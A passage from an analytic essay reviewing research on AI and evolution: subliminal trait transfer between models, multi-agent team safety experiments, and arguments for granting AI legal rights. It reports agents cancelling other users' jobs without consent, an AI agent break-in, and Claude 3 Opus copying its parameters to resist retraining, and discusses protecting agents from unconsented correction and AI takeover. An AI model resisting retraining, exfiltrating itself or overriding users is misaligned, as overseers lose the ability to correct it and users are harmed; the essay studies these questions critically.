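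The effect can be fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from about 9% to as much as 50% when the test began with the same standard instructions as the training. With different instructions or none, it never exceeded 20%. In their experiments, the effect appeared only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training a small add-on, and not when they retrained all the parameters.

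In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how closely related the teacher and student models have to be. They used small models from the Pythia family, which includes several pretrained versions that differ in known ways. They compared each student with control students trained on an unbiased teacher's numbers. The table gives the share of students that favoured the teacher's animal more than any control did, and the median rise in the animal's probability among those students.

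| Relation between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training text | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

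Transfer was much stronger between closely related models, but even models of different designs could pass on a preference. The effects between different Pythia models were often largest after long training that also damaged the students' general command of language. Part of the signal was simply how often each number tended to come first. When Tang and colleagues kept only those frequencies and replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers, 40–92% of the effect survived in Pythia models. The effect also appeared when they retrained all of a model's parameters, so it does not always require LoRA.

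Sharing a base model with the teacher mattered much less when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from finished lists. Developers often use this method to train small models from large ones. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In 13 of the 30 pairs, the teacher passed on more of the preference than a teacher made from the student's own base model did.

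Shared descent therefore predicts well which models can influence each other through lists of numbers, but predicts poorly when they learn from full probabilities. Viruses also spread more easily between closely related hosts but sometimes jump to distant ones. A family tree that records only fine-tuning will miss transfers between models when the teacher is not the student's ancestor. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found the effect in models that process images, so it is not confined to text. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify an acquired trait from the changes in the student's parameters, without the data that carried it.

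### Could people and AI become one evolutionary individual?

Hendrycks treats AI systems as a population that competes with people. Rainey considers whether people and AI could instead become parts of a single evolutionary individual, an idea he had earlier explored with Michael Hochberg (2025). When mitochondria became part of the cell, two independent lineages merged. Here, one lineage would have produced the new part itself, which Rainey calls an autogenic transition. He describes three routes:

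- AI systems last for a long time without reproducing, and change which people have the most children. A matchmaking system that influenced who met whom might do this. Human evolution would change, but a person and an AI would not reproduce as a unit. Rainey's borderline case is a society in which people can have children only in conjunction with a particular AI system.
- AI systems copy themselves, vary and evolve, and some lineages form partnerships with people. The partners' interests could diverge, so each side would need ways to punish cheating or choose better partners.
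- Each child grows up with an AI system as part of its development and passes it on to its own children.

A pair of one person and one AI would count as an evolutionary individual only if such pairs differed from one another, reproduced as pairs, passed on their differences, and left more or fewer descendants because of them. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026), a summary of Rainey's paper, stresses that he doesn't predict this will happen.

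For the route through childhood to produce a new kind of individual, AI would have to pass down through families in a way that languages mostly don't. Many children already use AI, but children also grow up with language, and Rainey doesn't count people and their language as a new kind of individual. Suppose parents give their daughter the AI tutor that taught them, along with decades of notes, and she later gives it to her son. If each family's tutor were different, and some tutors led to larger families, selection could act on family and tutor together. At present, a company can update one model for millions of customers at once, which removes many of the differences between families. People can also switch to another company's model at any time, and most models go out of use long before a child who grew up with them has children.

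## What a classification of agents changes for alignment

A classification of agents would help people align AI systems if agents of the same kind tended to fail in the same ways or respond to the same remedies. In 2025 the Equilibria Network, a non-profit that studies collective intelligence, proposed a "phylogeny of agents" with this aim. The phylogeny would trace how academic fields came to describe agents. The idea is that economists, biologists and cognitive scientists each developed models suited to what they had to predict, much as Darwin's finches evolved beaks suited to different foods.

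### One colony, three descriptions

The proposal's main example is an ant colony. An economist can describe it as a market in which scent trails work like prices, because a strong trail signals a rich food source and attracts more workers. A biologist can describe it as a single organism whose ants are like cells. A cognitive scientist can describe it as a mind that keeps its memories in the trails and directs its attention by sending out workers.

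The proposal's next example is a firm made up entirely of AI agents. An economist might call the firm aligned because it obeys market rules and makes money for its shareholders. A decision theorist might agree because the agents pursue the objectives they were given. A researcher who studies cooperation might call it misaligned because it drives a race between companies that leaves everyone worse off. A biologist might find it efficient but as fragile as a field planted with a single variety of wheat. Someone relying on only one of these descriptions could solve the wrong problem.

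These verdicts differ mainly in whose wishes count, and their conflict has little to do with kinds of agency. An economist can describe how a firm serves its shareholders while harming its neighbours, so asking "aligned with whom?" would expose the same conflict. The biologist's warning is more useful, because it predicts a failure that the other descriptions might miss.

One reader objected that the ants behave the same way whatever an observer has in mind. The reader compared descriptions of them to the clusters people see in a grid of identical dots, which come and go while the grid stays the same. On this view, the project would produce a family tree of ideas about agency, and choosing a different idea would not change what any AI does. The proposal's author replied that the aim is to learn why each field's tools took the form they did, not to reveal the true nature of ant colonies, and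 that these tools produce successful predictions, whereas seeing clusters in a grid predicts nothing.

This is a reasonable defence of the descriptions, but it means accepting that the phylogeny classifies methods rather than agents. The phylogeny can therefore help with alignment only if it leads someone to a prediction or remedy they would otherwise have missed. The history of these methods also probably does not form a tree. Biologists, for example, took game theory from mathematicians and economists and adapted it to animals.

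### When does a group become an agent?

Jonas Hallgren, a co-director of the network, has since studied when a collection of parts becomes an agent with goals of its own. His *Open Questions In Collective Agency* (2025) sets out four mathematical approaches but no unified theory. One is to look for a boundary through which all influence between inside and outside must pass. But cells, organs and whole animals all have such boundaries, so finding one doesn't show which of them is the agent.

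Another approach, from the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, looks for the level of detail at which a system's present state best determines its next one. Suppose that an ant colony is either resting or foraging on one of three trails. At each step, a resting colony stays at rest and a foraging colony picks one of the three trails at random. If an experimenter starts the colony in each of the four states equally often, the uncertainty about its next state is 2 bits. Knowing the present state leaves log₂3 ≈ 1.58 bits of uncertainty if the colony is foraging and none if it is resting, which averages 1.19 bits. The present state therefore supplies

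2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

If the experimenter distinguishes only "foraging" from "resting" and starts the colony in each equally often, the present state gives 1 bit of information. The coarser description does better because it omits the choice of trail, which has no lasting effect.

The formula in Hallgren's draft can't produce these results. It sums logarithms of ratios that never exceed 1, so the total can't be positive, but the draft's graph shows positive values. Hallgren warns on a personal website that language models helped write the current drafts and that they are "systematically overconfident".

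Hallgren (2026), in *Towards a Langlands Program for Collective Intelligence*, proposes a common mathematical language for four research traditions and compares how they treat the management of a shared resource such as a fishery. Game theory highlights each fisher's incentive to take too much now, while models from physics highlight the threshold beyond which the stock suddenly collapses. The draft presents the benefits of combining the traditions mostly as hopes. Jan Kulveit is similarly tentative in *Hierarchical Agency*, where he says he has no satisfactory account of what makes a group a real agent and not just several agents in one place.

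### Sensible agents, poor results

In the research workshop outline *Foundations of Agentic Systems Theory (FAST)*, Miehling, Reinecke and colleagues ask which mechanisms from biology and sociology carry over to groups of language-model agents. Researchers can test part of this question without deciding which groups are agents. If groups need different treatment from individuals, aligning each member will not be enough to align the group.

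*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes nine agents that each had to send a job to one of two services. Service A had been out of action but could now handle six jobs, and service B could handle two. All nine agents received the same evidence that A was working again, and none could see what the others chose. When they all chose A, six jobs got done and B went unused. If each had chosen A with a probability of 0.81, they would have completed 7.29 jobs on average, and with a plan they could have completed eight. Each agent made sensible use of the evidence, so improving their individual judgement would not have solved the problem.

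### Teams with a shared goal

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams running on the same model, using five Anthropic models. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000. It couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 patients in the test set had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and lower costs.

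Each team had a project manager and eight programmers, each of whom wrote one part of the program. The researchers ran each combination of model and set-up about 30 times. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases that the programs caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 and at most 5 for the other two models. In a second task, the agents built a program to recommend news articles and had to balance getting views against limiting misinformation. On this task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models' gaps were 12 to 17 points. A model's performance alone, or in one kind of team, is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in another kind of team.

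The table shows how much each change improved on the ordinary team's safety score, in percentage points, after allowing for differences between the models.

| Set-up | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

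The most reliable remedy was to use both a safety lead and a safety document. The safety lead was a programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change anyone's code. The manager wrote the safety document before dividing up the work. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer to take responsibility for the whole program did not reliably help either.

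Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and less likely to try to fix a danger they had noticed. When the researchers controlled for testing, noticing and fixing, the gap fell from 24.1 points to 3.9, a drop of 84%. In the news task, the same adjustment reduced the gap by only 16%, which was not statistically significant, so something else must explain most of that gap. The 84% drop doesn't prove that these behaviours caused the sepsis gap, because the researchers observed them rather than assigning them.

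Developers usually want an agent to keep to its assigned part, since an agent that rewrites other people's code without permission can be dangerous. In these teams, that restraint often meant that nobody took care of the work as a whole.

Ten further tasks involved writing consulting proposals, some for unethical requests such as evading sanctions. Teams running on the older Opus 4.1 scored lower on ethics than a single agent, but teams with an independent ethics lead scored higher than the single agent. The gap between teams and single agents was smaller for most of the newer models.

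### Agents that serve different people

Members of a team may also have conflicting instructions. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams in which each user had a separate agent with a single coordinator that served everyone. It tested up to five models in 77 scenarios across four settings. The table gives its results for Claude Opus 5, with teams whose agents could communicate.

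| Setting | Team compared with coordinator | Effective remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers share a computing budget | 30% of the best possible result, against 64% | A lead told to rank jobs by value, except in the largest teams |
| Programmers share a queue for adding code before a deadline | 81% against 92% | Telling every agent the order of priority |
| Patients need urgent appointments at a full clinic | 70.5% of cases handled successfully, against 84.3% | Stricter booking instructions, which raised the team to 95.3% |
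| Friends place a joint order or booking | Honoured a particular user's request about half as often | Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages |

Agents in larger teams often did nothing. When the number of researchers sharing a budget rose from four to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. With joint orders, the user's request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but often too late for the agent to take it into account. Of the failed Opus 5 orders, 73% honoured the request when rerun with the block in place, compared with 46% in a plain rerun. Letting only a lead place the order made almost no difference (47%).

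Teams sometimes did worse with more communication. In the clinic, where agents could already read shared patient notes, Opus 5 teams did better without direct messages (81.0%) than with them (69.5%).

In the budget setting, the group's result also conflicted with consideration for its members. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so an evaluator who looked only at the total score would have favoured the agents that overrode other users.

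A group of agents can coordinate well and still be unsafe. Paliskara and colleagues cite the break-in at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents did serious harm while working toward a shared goal.

### Do organisms offer the same remedies?

Bodies and insect colonies hold together partly by suppressing conflict between their parts. The agents in Srinivasan's teams had no such conflict, because they were copies of one model with one shared task. In this respect they were like the cells of a body, but they still neglected the whole. Mutual review, their closest equivalent to the policing in an insect colony, was unreliable.

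The most successful remedy gave one agent responsibility for the whole and authority over the others' work. No cell in a body or ant in a harvester colony has this role, so human organisations are a much better comparison. Srinivasan and colleagues took the idea of diffusion of responsibility from studies showing that people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present.

The agents in Paliskara's teams had competing interests, somewhat like unrelated partners in evolution. Mitochondria and their host cells came to share a reproductive fate, but nobody can arrange this for several people who want the same appointment. The remedies that worked instead gave agents clearer priorities or made sure they used what others had told them. An ant colony also depends on its members passing information to each other, but the remedies were not based on ants.

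These experiments support the prediction that groups of agents need different treatment from individuals, but knowing that agents form a group is not enough to determine which treatment they need. Having a lead helped with the shared computing budget but barely helped with joint orders. The right treatment depended on whether the agents lacked responsibility, priorities or information.

### Rules matched to an agency profile

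Kasirzadeh and Gabriel designed their agency profiles to help regulators match safeguards to a system's capacities. For instance, a regulator might let an agent prepare payments freely but require a person's approval before it sends them. This approach only requires that people can compare capacities across different systems, whether or not those systems are alive or related to animals.

In experiments comparing teams with single agents, Mythos Preview showed the largest difference between the two on one task and the smallest on another, so a profile of the model would not have predicted how its teams behaved. Regulators would need to assess the whole team in the setting where it works, which would mean deciding what counts as part of the system.

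### Giving AI a drive

Shkolnikov (2026), in *Artificial Id*, proposes adding a component that decides whether an agent should continue, stop or change what it is doing. Programmers now write most of the rules for these decisions by hand, whereas the new component would adapt to the agent's circumstances. A language model would then work out how to implement its decisions. The component would resemble simple organisms such as bacteria, which continually adjust their behaviour without general reasoning.

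Shkolnikov tested part of the idea in a simulated dish with a controller that had only 20 parameters. Each controller steered a body for a limited time, which ran down 20 times more slowly near food. When the time ran out, a slightly altered copy of a surviving controller took over the body. The controllers had no instruction to look for food, but those that stayed near it lasted longer and left more copies.

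In the first version of the dish, an approximate signal already pushed the body toward the food. The controllers evolved a constant backward push that held the body just inside the feeding area, without using their senses. When Shkolnikov made the signal out of date, the controllers evolved to sense the food and spent 68–86% of their time near it in three runs, compared with 40.5% for the best constant push. Shkolnikov then swapped the left and right food signals. Controllers that could no longer evolve spent less than 1% of their time near food, while those that could evolve recovered to above 40.5% in every run.

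The simulation shows useful adaptation, but it resembles a bacterium's adaptation only to a limited extent. *E. coli* adjusts its own receptors within seconds, whereas in the simulation the population changed while each controller stayed the same. Shkolnikov acknowledges this difference. He also did not test the proposed combination with a language model.

The backward push is a warning for alignment because selection favoured whatever kept controllers going, with a result the designer had not expected. Shkolnikov points out that a drive could likewise erode an agent's good behaviour if bad behaviour helped the agent persist, and therefore wants permissions and firm limits kept outside the part that adapts. Such a drive might also give an AI system more reason to resist being switched off, though the experiment did not test this.

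### Bounded alignment

Minai (2025) argues in *Bounded Alignment* that we should expect no more of generally intelligent machines than of trained animals and well-behaved people. An agent meets this standard if its behaviour is "almost always acceptable" to almost everyone it affects. Minai thinks perfect alignment is impossible because useful agents need autonomy, creativity and the ability to keep learning, and these abilities also let them deceive and disobey.

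Minai recommends making AI more like animals, with similar drives and ways of processing information, so that people can understand its motives. We have some idea why a bird flies away from us, because we also run from danger. Minai also recommends teaching AI values in stages from the beginning, as people do with children and puppies. He compares the usual method of correcting a model's behaviour only after pretraining to civilising an adult raised by wolves.

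The paper reports no experiment, and AI systems are only partly like animals. A puppy is easy to house-train partly because people have bred dogs for thousands of years. A child learns values while its brain is still maturing, but nobody has shown that a language model passes through comparable stages. Developers could test the proposal by training two models on the same material, giving one lessons about values throughout training and the other the same lessons only at the end. The drives that would make an AI easier to understand include self-preservation, which could also make it harder to control.

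The standard for acceptable behavior becomes more demanding with scale. Behaving acceptably 99.99% of the time is very good for a dog, but a model with that record and a billion conversations a day would still behave unacceptably in 100,000 of them.

### A social contract with artificial agents

*Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) argues that trying to control advanced AI will teach it to deceive us. An agent that expects its developers to retrain or delete it for having the wrong values has a reason to hide those values. The paper instead proposes a social contract that gives AI systems legal rights in return for obeying the law. Such a system would own its parameters and the computers it needs, and deleting it would be a crime. Trust and rights would grow gradually on both sides.

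To qualify as a full agent, a system would need to protect its own continuity, start actions by itself, keep its beliefs and intentions over time, respond to reasons, and have a stable character. Sekatskaya thinks current models already, to some degree, protect their own continuity and respond to reasons. The main evidence is an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus learned that Anthropic planned to train it toward goals that conflicted with its own. In one version, the model tried to copy its parameters elsewhere 35–80% of the time when it had the chance, compared with 0.5% when it had no information about such training.

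This is evidence that a model can act to protect its values, but it isn't the self-maintenance of a living cell. In the reasoning that Sekatskaya quotes, the model's stated worry was that training would change its values, which a ban on deletion would not prevent. Sekatskaya therefore also wants to protect such agents from any changes they don't consent to. But if developers discovered an agent's harmful goals only after it had this protection, they could not correct those goals without its consent.

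The proposal also draws on convergent evolution. Many social species might need a norm against killing members of their own group, for example, so AI systems that have to cooperate might adopt similar norms. Nobody has shown this, and models that learned from human writing can't provide independent evidence of it. Even if AI systems did adopt such norms, they might apply them only to one another once they no longer needed people.

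Sekatskaya also gives reasons for a contract that don't depend on this likeness. AI systems with secure rights would have less to gain from a risky takeover, and several could join with people to stop one that attempted it. This is plausible while no system or alliance is strong enough to win. If a takeover became easy and safe, the contract would offer much weaker protection.

A contract also needs identifiable parties. Sekatskaya leaves open how the law should count agents that can copy themselves. If a company runs a million copies of one model, the law could count them as a million citizens, one citizen, or parts of a larger group. Votes, property and punishment would work very differently in each case.
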